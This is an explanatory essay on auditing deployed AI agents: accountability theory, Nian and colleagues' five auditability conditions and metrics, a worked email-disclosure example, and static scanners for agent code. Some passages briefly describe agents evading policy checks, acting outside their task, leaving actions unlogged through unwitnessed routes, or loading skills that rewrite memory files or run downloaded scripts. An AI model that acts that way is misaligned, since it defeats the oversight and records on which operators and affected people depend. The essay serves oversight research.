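# Auditing autonomous AI agents after deployment: accountability, auditability and the evidence they need

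## Accountability, auditability and auditing: what each word means

An AI agent is a large language model running inside software that lets it take actions, through tools, over many steps. Besides returning text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, delete a file, send a message or pay a bill. Auditing an agent after deployment means working out from evidence what it did, checking that conduct against the rules that applied, and settling who was responsible. The subject is new, but most of its vocabulary comes from public administration, financial auditing and computer security, where the words did not all mean the same thing.

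*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents in live use that delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, where mistakes are hard to reverse.

### How an agent takes one step

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The harness, which is all the code around the model, does the rest of the agent's work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and presents it as the core of agents in general.

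The harness begins by assembling a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, some facts about the machine it is running on, and finally the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request to take an action, such as running a command, and it gives the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message and no tool calls. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

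The model acts on the outside world only through the harness or a tool the harness calls, so a reliable record of an action has to be made there. The model's closing message can't replace that record, because it is just more text from the model. In Bolin's example, the message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the actual output of such a run is the file on the disk.

The model also retains nothing between queries, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last, and a transcript of the run accumulates as a by-product. For a short run, this transcript is a decent start on an audit record, but its purpose is to supply context for the next query. When it grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute. In Codex, the substitute includes an encrypted item that whoever runs the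 agent cannot read. The model's reasoning is also partly hidden, since it comes as a readable summary attached to encrypted content. The company running the agent may therefore be unable to read some of what shaped the next action.

### The email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with an incident in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. People at the company want to know what happened, whether it broke company policy, and who or what was responsible.

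In the loop, this is at least three tool calls (read, query, send) with model output in between. The model may have copied a field it had no reason to include, or the outside service may have returned another customer's details. Compaction may have dropped an instruction about confidential data. An employee may have approved the draft without reading it, or an administrator may have given the agent access to records it never needed. Any of these could have produced the same email, so the email is good evidence of the disclosure but not of what caused it.

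Nian and colleagues judge that the company's questions could not be answered with confidence for most deployed systems. From the literature, they conclude that records often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and that operators seldom protect those records against undetected changes.

### The definitions, and an older one

In their definitions, accountability is the goal. A system reaches it when someone auditing it can tell whether its conduct broke any policy and, if so, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the email case, the company's system is auditable or not from the moment the agent runs, even if nobody complains.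 Auditing starts with the complaint, and it cannot create evidence that nobody kept.

This definition of accountability is odd next to older usage because nobody in it has to answer to anyone. Writing about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't impose them and relies on a parliament to apply pressure. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being answerable from merely handing over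 information.

He also insists that transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not commit any particular body to scrutinising it. Control is broader than accountability, because someone can direct conduct through orders or financial incentives without any procedure for the actor to explain itself. By this definition, the permission settings on the email agent are a form of control, but they do not make anyone accountable.

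In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The phrase "accountable agent" can easily mean either. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, then formulating and applying standards for judging conduct and the reasons given for it, then building the capability to impose sanctions. Nian and colleagues' version, which does not quite match either of Bovens's concepts, includes the fact-finding and the checking against a standard but not the sanctions.

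An AI agent also fits poorly as an actor in Bovens's sense, because his actors are people and organisations, which can have obligations and can be fined or lose their reputation. Software can generate a justification on request, but it cannot suffer those penalties. When the recipient complains, the actor is therefore the company that operates the agent, the model's developer or an employee, and the forum is whoever can make that party answer. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. If we combine them, accountability is the state in which an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility, and someone has to answer for the result.

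### Making things auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. Nian and colleagues' definition does not include independence. Verma and colleagues mostly discuss audits of a system, which examine its training data, documentation and risk management, often before deployment. An audit of the email would instead examine an event, and the company could hold a clean certificate for its agent without knowing why the agent sent that email. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing the causes of harm in multi-agent systems, also distinguishes between auditing systems and auditing events, and focuses on the properties an event's records need to support accountability.

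Verma and colleagues also quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". In Nian and colleagues' scheme, a system is auditable before anyone audits it, whereas Power sees auditing as partly a matter of negotiating what will count as acceptable knowledge and creating an environment receptive to it. Power's account seems right for agents, and the process he describes seems healthy up to a point, since a company may never think to store the name of the person who approved an email until an auditor asks for it.

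Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, treats the audit trail as a process that produces auditable accounts and also shapes the dispositions of the people inside the organisation. Its background is research on why organisations adopt practices of doubtful effectiveness. One answer is that the practices confer legitimacy. One risk is that a company logs whatever is easy to log, passes its audits, and still cannot explain the email.

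*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of making agents auditable. Developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and in multi-agent systems, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, keeps the audit trails coherent. Its definition requires that an agent's actions remain reconstructible and verifiable "by authorised parties", a phrase that Nian and colleagues' definition lacks. This leaves the question of who, if anyone, has that authority.

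### Can there be accountability without auditability?

Nian and colleagues' central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to a tautology on their own definitions. Accountability means that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility from the record, and auditability means that the record contains enough to do so, so the first requires the second. Their more substantive claims are that the evidence must include what their five conditions specify and that nobody can add it afterwards. These are engineering claims and could be wrong in detail. The support so far consists of tests of separate mechanisms, all with tools that Nian and colleagues developed, and they acknowledge that they have not carried a complete audit of a deployed system through to a verdict.

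Auditability is clearly not sufficient for accountability in Bovens's sense. Suppose the company has a perfect record of the email run, with every prompt, tool call and approval cryptographically protected, but the recipient has no right to see it, no regulator can demand it, and the company's management would rather not look at it. The system is auditable, but nobody is accountable because there is no forum. *AUDITA* cites a distinction between four responsibility gaps that learning systems can open up: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. It aims its evidence only at culpability and public accountability.

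It is harder to say whether accountability requires auditability. One counterexample is strict liability, a legal rule under which a party must pay for certain harms even if nobody proves fault. If such a rule covered the email, the injured customer would collect by producing it and showing that it came from the company and did damage. Nobody would have to reconstruct the tool calls. Bovens describes a similar case for public bodies, with an actor, a forum and a real consequence but hardly any auditability. When many officials contribute to a decision, a court can hold the organisation to account for the collective outcome without worrying too much about which official did what.

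The counterexample seems to work, but it shows less than it first appears to. The claimant must still connect the harm to this company, which is easy with an email but might not be with a payment that passed through several firms' agents. The rule also determines who pays, but not whether the agent broke a policy. After paying, the company will need evidence to decide whether to sue the outside service, discipline the employee, cut off the agent's access to customer records, or do all three. The company has also paid without explaining anything, and Bovens counts explanation as part of accountability. The original claim is still useful in a narrower form. Although a court can make someone pay without an auditable system, nobody can establish whether the agent complied, or divide responsibility among the people and components behind it, without one.

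### Observability, monitoring, explainability and alignment

Companies that run agents often have tools and safeguards that already seem to cover this, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what auditability adds.

Observability, the concept closest to auditability, means that engineers can see what a running system is doing, usually through traces and dashboards. A dashboard for the email agent might display prompts, tool names, timings and errors, which is roughly what an engineer needs to fix a slow query. If it omits who approved the sending and what category of data the records held, and if anybody with database access can edit what it shows, the company has observability without auditability. Nian and colleagues use a very similar example to answer the objection that observability is enough. They add that *AgentOps*, a 2024 paper by Dong and colleagues that surveyed 17 observability tools,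 acknowledges that traces may miss links between steps. The objection has some merit, because a good trace provides most of the raw material and a vendor could add the missing fields and protection against editing. But a vendor who does that has built for auditability, so the only remaining disagreement is over what to call it.

Monitoring is watching a system while it runs so that a person or a program can raise an alarm or step in. Its strongest form is blocking, in which software checks each action before it happens and refuses the bad ones. By Nian and colleagues' assessment, the research systems AgentSpec and AGrail both check actions as they occur but hold the run's history in memory, leaving no durable record for a later audit. One objection to auditing is that runtime blocking matters more, because it can prevent a disclosure and an audit after the fact cannot. Nian and colleagues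 reply that blocking creates questions of its own. Somebody may ask why the software refused a legitimate email, why it allowed a bad one, or who overrode it.

The email in the example was sent, perhaps because the company had no blocker, the blocker's rules missed the case, or a person let it through. Finding out which happened requires a record. Blocking and auditing work well together, because software that intercepts every action can also easily record it. But a company can have auditability without monitoring, for example by keeping a complete, sealed log that nobody opens until a complaint arrives.

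Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is explainable. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular sentence, but an auditor with the right record can establish that policy required approval before customer data left the company, that an agent emailed the data, and that nobody approved it. Conversely, anyone can follow a one-page scoring rule that decides which customers get a refund, but if the company kept no inputs, nobody can say why a particular customer didn't get one. The agent example depends on a rule a machine can check. Nian and colleagues leave rules that call for judgement, such as one against disclosing "information that could identify the customer", outside what their framework can decide, and the email may well fall under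 such a rule.

Alignment is the effort to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people want from it. Nian and colleagues argue that auditability matters even when a model is well aligned, because many failures in deployed agents originate outside the model: a tool misbehaves, an outside service changes, someone updates a component, or a person approves the wrong thing. In the email case, the outside service could return one customer's address under another's name, and even a well-aligned model would pass it on. They also cite Li and Zhao (2026), who argue that refusal training transfers poorly to agents. On their account, an agent does harm when it acts with more authority than the user gave it, and nothing in the text that the model reads reveals the mismatch. Auditability therefore depends on how well the system is instrumented, however well or badly the model is aligned. If a thoroughly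 misaligned model ran in a well-instrumented system, an audit would still be possible and would find many violations.

The company still needs records even if the agent truthfully reports what it did, because an agent asked the next morning answers from whatever history the harness kept. If compaction removed the part where the outside service returned the wrong address, even a truthful agent may give the wrong answer.

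## What an audit of an agent must be able to establish

One way to work out what evidence an audit needs is to write down the finding it should end in, then ask what each part of that finding rests on. Nian and colleagues do this with a verdict made of five slots:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The term r is the responsible component, or the chain of people and components behind the action, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record from undetected change. A full verdict on the email from the previous section might read, "The agent sent this text to this address at 14:02, after a policy check had blocked a first attempt and an employee had approved a second. This complied with the rule on approvals. The chain of responsibility runs from the mail tool through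 the agent to the employee who set the task, and digital signatures protect the supporting records."

An audit of an agent needs a record that meets five conditions. Action recoverability means that the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. Lifecycle coverage means that it also contains the rest of the run around those actions, including retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handoffs. Policy checkability means that a machine can decide from the record whether an action complied with policy. Responsibility attribution requires a trail from the component that executed the action back to whoever started the task, and evidence integrity requires that nobody could have changed the record unnoticed.

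If the record lacks integrity, an auditor can't trust what it contains about the other four conditions. Policy checkability depends on the first two conditions, because a machine can't check a rule against actions or phases that are missing from the record. Attribution is separate from compliance, since an auditor may know that the agent broke a rule without knowing on whose behalf it acted.

### How to measure the conditions

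Nian and colleagues model a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and some context, such as who called it and whether anyone had approved it. The audit record consists of a set of entries and an integrity mechanism, and each entry is a partial observation of one or more steps. An auditor can recover whatever the entries together preserve about a step.

Let N be the number of policy-relevant steps that actually occurred, and C the number about which the record preserves at least one field. The first two measures are:

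Action coverage rate = C ÷ N

Record fidelity = the average, over the C covered steps, of (needed fields recovered ÷ needed fields)

The "needed" fields are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct the step's effect on the outside world. A log that lists every tool call but omits all the arguments and results has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity close to 0.

For the phases, Nian and colleagues cut the run into segments, each an unbroken stretch of steps in the same phase. A segment counts as observed if the auditor can infer from the record both that it existed and which phase it was. With Q segments in total and O observed:

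Lifecycle phase coverage = O ÷ Q

Gap burden = the total length of the unobserved segments, in steps or in time

The second number is there because a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean a gap of one step or of a thousand.

The next measure concerns structural policies, which are rules a machine can check from recorded fields. A check has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record. If D of K policies get one of the first two outcomes, and the record yields the entire responsibility chain for M of the N relevant steps, then:

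Structural policy decidability rate = D ÷ K

Attribution completeness = M ÷ N

Integrity is rated on a four-level scale, from no protection to signed entries. Three other measures describe how well an audit goes and how much work it takes: how long after a violation it can be determined from the record, the average length of the recovered chain, and the time it takes to verify the record's integrity. These three don't affect whether a run counts as auditable.

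The conventions for empty cases are mostly sensible. If no policy-relevant step occurred, coverage and fidelity are both 1. But decidability is also 1 when there are no policies, so an operator could get a perfect decidability score by writing no rules.

### The email run in numbers

Suppose the run behind the email had eight policy-relevant steps in five phases: retrieval (three steps), drafting (two), a blocked first send, a human approval and the final send (one each). The log contains neither the blocked send nor the approval. Each of the other six steps needs five fields, namely the tool's name, its arguments, the time, the data it returned and whether it succeeded, and the log preserves only the first three. Four policies apply:

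- a person must approve any email containing customer data before the agent sends it;
- the agent may query only one named outside service;
- it may request records only for the customer named in the task;
- it must never try to email anyone but that customer.

A checker can use the tool names and arguments recorded in the log to determine compliance with every policy except the approval policy. The log preserves the full responsibility chain for two steps, both in retrieval.

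| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 6 of 8 steps | 0.75 |
| Record fidelity | 3 of 5 fields, for each of the 6 logged steps | 0.6 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 3 of 5 phases | 0.6 |
| Gap burden | 1 blocked send + 1 approval | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate | 3 of 4 policies | 0.75 |
| Attribution completeness | 2 of 8 steps | 0.25 |

The auditor can establish that the disclosure happened, because the arguments of the final send include the text and the address. The arguments of the queries show whose records the agent asked for. But because the log doesn't include returned data, the auditor can't tell whether the outside service or the model introduced the disclosed details, and the two cases would need different fixes.

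The missing phases cause a different problem, because without them the log looks like a clean run in which the agent retrieved, drafted and sent. Nian and colleagues use almost this case, with a blocked attempt, a modified retry and an approval, to show that an auditor without the context cannot distinguish a clean execution from a retry that bypassed a policy check. In this example an employee did approve the final send, so the company complied with its approval policy but cannot prove it.

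The log shows which agent and mail tool were responsible for the final send but nothing further back, so the auditor cannot name the employee whose task led to it. Suppose the log is also stored in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit. Then even the findings above hold only if nobody has edited it.

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable with respect to a set of policies, a record and a list of thresholds when coverage, fidelity, phase coverage, decidability, attribution and integrity each reach their threshold and gap burden does not exceed its own. A high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. If a company set every fractional threshold at 0.6, the email run would pass on everything except attribution and so would not be auditable. Because the definition applies to a single run, one run of an agent can be auditable and the next not, if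 a different tool or a longer task leaves different gaps.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns policies like the one on approvals. To decide a policy π, a checker needs a set of fields, F(π). The relevant steps are those whose recorded fields could help, which for an approval rule include the approval as well as the send. The proposition states that if some field in F(π) is missing from the records of all of these steps, π cannot be decided from the record.

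For π to be decidable, the fields recovered from all those steps must together include every field in F(π). The missing field is not recovered from any of them, so π is not decidable.

This is useful to anyone designing a log, although it comes close to restating the definition of decidability and Nian and colleagues themselves call it "not a deep result". If the log's schema (the list of fields it can record) has no field for an approver, every policy about approvals is undecidable in every run, and adding more entries in the same format won't change that.

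The proposition can be too pessimistic, depending on what "required" means. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) studies the same problem for medical privacy, using logs in which each basic fact is true, false or unknown. One of its example policies allows a hospital to send a patient's health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. If the log shows consent but doesn't record the purpose, the hospital complied whatever the purpose was. So if F(π) lists every field that a policy mentions, the proposition gives the wrong result for rules with an "or". It holds if F(π) contains only the fields needed to decide the particular case, but then the policy alone doesn't determine F(π).

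Even if every field an audit needs appears somewhere in the log, the audit may not reach an answer. If the log records who approved one email but not the next, the auditor still can't tell whether the second email was compliant.

A log may also fail to record how events are related. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a factual question only if it classifies events in the terms the question uses and captures the relation the answer depends on. To decide whether confidential customer data reached the recipient of an email, an auditor needs a label marking the data as confidential and a link showing that the email's text derived from it. A log with one entry for reading the customer record and another for sending the email has neither. This is compatible with Proposition 1, since a designer could add "data category" and "derived from"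 as fields, but it shows that a log can have many fields and still lack the important link. Janssen has designed an experiment to test the claim but has not reported results. In it, panels of experts would try to answer such questions from bare logs, logs with derivation links and fully labelled records.

Garg and colleagues also offer a more useful result than "undecidable" when information is missing. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing only the facts it couldn't determine. For the email, the remaining question might be whether a person approved the send before 14:02, which the auditor could ask the employee or check in another system. When more evidence arrives, the algorithm runs again on the residual policy. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) takes a related approach, calling a run conditionally compliant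 if it would fit the rules provided that certain unrecorded events took place.

### Steps that nobody recorded

An auditor who had only the log of the email run would not know that coverage was 0.75. The log has six entries and does not show that the run had eight steps, so the auditor would divide six by six and get 1. Phase coverage, gap burden and attribution completeness have the same problem, because each needs a count of what actually happened. Fidelity and decidability are easier to calculate, since an auditor can list the required fields and the policies without knowing how many steps are missing.

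Nian and colleagues concede part of this, noting that phase coverage does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They call this an open measurement problem and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Markers would probably help when a harness loses entries halfway through a phase, but they wouldn't help when it writes nothing for the phase at all.

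These measures therefore work best in testing, where the tester controls the run and can count the steps independently. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents take actions outside their task, uses a small program to intercept shell commands such as deletions and downloads, and a second observer to read the agent's official event stream. An action is recorded even if only one of them catches it.

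An audit of a live system must be able to establish whether any actions are missing from the record. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for forensic records of multi-agent systems, places witnesses at points every agent must pass through to act, such as model queries, tool calls and writes to memory. Each witness numbers its entries in order, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This gives the auditor a total count of actions, but only of those that go through a witness. If an agent found another route to the outside world, its actions there would leave no gap.

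### Why a prohibition is hard to clear

The missing count matters most for rules of the form "never do X". Under the fourth policy in the email run, the agent must never try to email anyone but the customer. The one send in the log went to the customer, so a checker would return "comply", and the table above counts the policy as decided. But the blocked first attempt may have been addressed to a journalist. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case, because it concerns fields missing from the relevant steps, and the logged send has every field the checker needs. The decidability rate of 0.75 is therefore too high, because it counts this policy as decided.

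One recorded violation can show that an agent broke a prohibition, but to show that it complied, an auditor needs evidence about every step that could have broken the rule. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhao and colleagues (2026) develop this asymmetry for claims that cover many actions. In their example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. They first rewrite this as the checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand. The firm has the agent's log, a log of permissions from a separate authorisation server, and a delivery log from the gateway that all its external mail passes through.

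In their example, the gateway shows that one email went out on 6 March, and the server's log contains no permission covering it. This contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete for the period. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so they answer "undecidable", because a permission missing from a damaged record may well have existed. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a permission.

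Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never supply that support. Suppose the claim is true in one month, and a second month differs only in one extra, unapproved email that the agent sent and did not log. The agent's log is identical in both months, so any rule that uses only that log must return the same result for both. "Supported" would be false for the second month, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". The proof assumes, reasonably for a first result, that the agent and its team may leave actions out but never invent them, and that outside record-keepers such as the gateway are accurate. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching, ran no agent, and have not tested the method.

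Runtime verification, the field that checks formal properties of software as it runs, has a similar asymmetry. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a monitor for a "never" property can only report a violation or an inconclusive result, because the software might still misbehave later. An auditor with a complete record of a finished run could properly return "comply", because nothing more can happen in that run. The obstacle is gaps in the record of past events, which Garg and colleagues treat as a separate kind of incompleteness from ignorance of the future.

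A coverage threshold below 1 is poorly suited to checking whether an agent obeyed a prohibition. If an agent sends 1,000 emails and the record covers 95% of them, 50 are missing, and any of those could have broken the rule. For prohibitions, the sensible requirement is full coverage of the kind of step that could break the rule, established from a source that the agent's harness doesn't write.

### Thresholds, meaning and the number five

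Nian and colleagues say that they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. They expect the right values to depend on a deployment's risks, regulators and policies, which is surely true but lets an operator choose whatever its current log already achieves. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example of a threshold in use, scoring whether the evidence from a safety test is sufficient to reconstruct the decision the test was about. Four sets of traces that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. In a synthetic pair, a release check blocked a version scoring 0.542 and passed a better-instrumented one at 0.667. This demonstrates that such a check can run, but it is no evidence that a threshold of about 0.6 is right.

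Proper calibration would need runs with known violations. Testers would gradually remove fields and entries from these runs and count how often auditors reach a wrong verdict. Zhao and colleagues outline such a test but have not yet carried it out.

The averages also weight every step equally, a problem that calibration alone wouldn't fix. If the email log had lost two retrieval steps instead of the blocked send and the approval, coverage would still be 0.75, but the auditor could decide whether the approval policy was followed. The six numbers are fine for comparing two versions of a log on the same set of runs, but they seem much weaker as a pass mark. An operator would do better to start from the specific policies it expects to answer for and check that an auditor could decide each one from the log.

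Many of those policies will be about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules out. A study of HIPAA, the main American law on medical records, gives some idea of how much this excludes. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on sending health information in its privacy rule. They estimated that a machine with suitable logs could settle every factual element in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the elements in another 24. The rest depend more on judgements, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. This is only one statute, and company policies for agents may be simpler, but it suggests that purely structural rules will often be a minority.

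A rule that depends on what a text means may still be auditable. Garg and colleagues' scheme leaves the judgement in the residual policy for a person to resolve. A machine could reduce the rule against identifying customers to one question, whether this text, sent to this person, identifies anyone, and a human auditor could then read the email to answer it. The record must contain the text for this to work, so fidelity is even more important for vague rules than for precise ones.

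Nian and colleagues claim that exactly five conditions are needed. They derive the number from the verdict, with one condition per slot, and argue that any proposed sixth either reduces to one of the five or constrains how people design an audit. They file timeliness under policy checkability and interpretability mostly under record fidelity, and they treat privacy as a constraint. They acknowledge that the argument is informal and doesn't prove the list complete. Their case that each condition is necessary is fairly good, because for each one they can describe a system that fails it while appearing to meet the other four. Whether the five are sufficient depends on whether they wrote the verdict with the right slots.

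The agent's reasons are the obvious candidate for a sixth slot. The verdict does not record why the agent acted, although Bovens would expect whoever answers for the email to explain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. One of the eight properties on Solozobov's list is whether someone could use the evidence to replay the decision under changed conditions. An earlier pilot by the same researcher, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), mapped example traces in six vendors' formats onto seven properties of a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the reasoning behind the decision was the only gap that did not depend on the format. One person did the classification, using one worked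 example per format, so the percentages cannot be used to rank vendors.

Whether an audit's verdict should consider the agent's reasons probably depends on the rule. An auditor can judge whether an agent followed an approval policy without knowing its reasons, but would need more than the five slots provide to find that it deliberately evaded the policy check.

### The Auditability Card

For everyday use, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure modelled on the "model cards" developers publish to document machine-learning models. It has six questions, one for each condition and one about what happens when the evidence fails. The right-hand column below shows how the company might answer for the email agent.

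| Subject | Question | Possible answer for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with name, arguments and time, but no returned data or success status |
| Phases | Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Retrieval, drafting and completed sends; no blocked sends or approvals |
| Policies | Which policies can a machine check? | Limits on services, records and recipients, for logged steps only; not the approval rule |
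| Attribution | What responsibility chain is available? | The tool and the agent; the employee for some steps only |
| Integrity | What protects the record from modification? | Nothing; administrators can edit it |
| Missing logs | What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No recovery procedure; the company would need the mail provider's records |

Nian and colleagues want papers that claim an agent is safe or ready to deploy to include the card, and they want benchmarks to require it. Agent frameworks would generate part of the card automatically from their configuration, and marketplaces for add-on skills would require one before publishing a skill. Nian and colleagues partly fill in a card for Aegis, their own tool for checking and recording actions before they run. Under missing logs, they report that the system has no built-in recovery.

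The card avoids the threshold problem because it asks for descriptions, not scores, but it is little help in any one dispute. Solozobov objects that it discloses facts about a system without scoring whether the evidence supports a specific claim. That seems right, because a company could answer all six questions honestly and still be unable to say whether anyone approved a particular email. Zhao and colleagues use the card more modestly, as an input to a worksheet for a single claim. Before anyone opens a log, the worksheet specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The card's answers help fill in three of the worksheet's entries: the records and their writers, the decision rule, and the gaps to fix next.

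Unlike the card, the worksheet also includes the question of who writes each record. For the email agent, the answer would be the harness in every case. A buyer who knew this would know that the company's log alone could not show that the agent had not broken a prohibition.

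## What can be learned from an agent's code before it runs

Part of an audit can start before the agent runs. The company with the email agent already has the harness's code, the configuration files that grant permissions, and the skills the agent may load (packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular kinds of task). Static analysis means examining all this without running it. Nian and colleagues list what a scan of the email agent could find. The skill that sends email might not write a structured log entry when the agent uses it. The query for customer records might have no approval hook, a point where the harness stops and waits for a person. The skill might also have no signature to show who published it and no version pin to fix the exact release the agent loads. An auditor can use these findings to identify where the record will be incomplete, but they don't prove that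 the agent will break a rule.

### How a scanner works

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner built mainly for agents written in Python. The scanner relies mainly on taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through the code. It marks where this data enters, including function parameters, web requests and the model's output. It then builds a graph of how values pass between variables and searches it for a path from an entry point to a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, a database query or a function that executes text as code. If the code cleans the data on the way, for example by escaping special characters, the scanner gives the finding a lower confidence rating.

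General-purpose scanners already do much of this, but Agent Audit adds special treatment for tool functions. In common agent frameworks, a programmer turns a function into a tool by writing a marker such as "@tool" above it, which lets the model choose the function's arguments. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, and the scanner multiplies that figure by 0.20 if the code cleans the input. A tool that passes the model's text straight to a shell scores 0.90, which produces a warning. If the tool properly escapes the text first, the score falls to 0.18 and the scanner suppresses the finding, as it does any finding below 0.30. Zhang and colleagues set these thresholds empirically, without a formal model.

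A separate scanner handles configuration files, mostly those for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to outside tools through programs called servers. It flags a server that can reach too much of the file system, requires no authentication, runs without a sandbox or comes from an unverified source. It can also compare a server's tools with an earlier baseline, because a server may change its tools after a review. Two more scanners search for leaked passwords and keys, and for excessive system privileges. The tool has 57 rules in total. A README in a public copy of its repository, *agent audit*, also lists checks for missing version pins and for agents that run without human approval, and these are the closest to what an auditor needs.

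The taint analysis doesn't follow data from one function into another. If the email agent's query tool passes the model's text to a helper function that runs the query, the scanner cannot trace the text to the query. It may still flag the helper, but only as an ordinary function, with the lower confidence.

### What the scans found

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Its recall (the share of real vulnerabilities found) was therefore 95.24%, and its precision (the share of reports that were real) was 86.96%. Of two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, with no false alarms from either. The reported recall is 23.8% for Semgrep and 29.7% for Bandit, but Bandit's hits and misses add up to only 37. Its recall would be about 26% if all 42 vulnerabilities were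 counted.

The test favours the new tool somewhat. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and 10 of its 42 vulnerabilities are in MCP configurations, where neither of the older scanners found anything. Another 12 are leaked credentials, of which Semgrep caught one. So the result mostly shows that a scanner needs rules written for agents to find their vulnerabilities. A security team could probably catch some of the vulnerabilities Semgrep missed by writing its own rules for it.

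Nian and colleagues, who include all three of the tool's developers, report a scan of six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Generative Agents, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical, and 64% fell under "tool misuse", meaning tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the model. Nian and colleagues conclude that the public default is "audit-blind".

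I would heavily discount the 617 findings as a count of defects. Only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. CodeAct's agents act by writing and running code, so unvalidated model output has to reach an interpreter for them to work. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with a marketplace for skills, it produced 680 raw findings, and automatic triage classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most concerned the broad privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. Of the remaining 65, the triage confirmed 31 and left 34 for a person to review. The false-positive rate may well be different for the six projects, but Nian and colleagues give no comparable breakdown for them.

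Two of the OpenClaw findings matter especially for audits. One skill contained an instruction to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions. A malicious skill could use the same route to change what the agent does long after the skill has run. Another skill contained a command to download a script from the internet and run it immediately. Nobody can tell from that skill what the agent will execute, because whoever controls the server can change the script at any time.

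A real weakness in the code may also be impossible to trigger. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, point out that a static scan can't show whether the model would choose the vulnerable tool during a task, or whether a permission check would stop the call. Their system maps an agent's components, weaknesses and guardrails as a graph and identifies paths from outside input to a dangerous operation. It then runs the agent through multi-turn conversations in a test environment to check whether an attack along those paths works. On the agent application LangFlow, they report that AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities that held up in execution and Agent Audit found none. They were testing their own tool, so this comparison needs the same caution as the last one.

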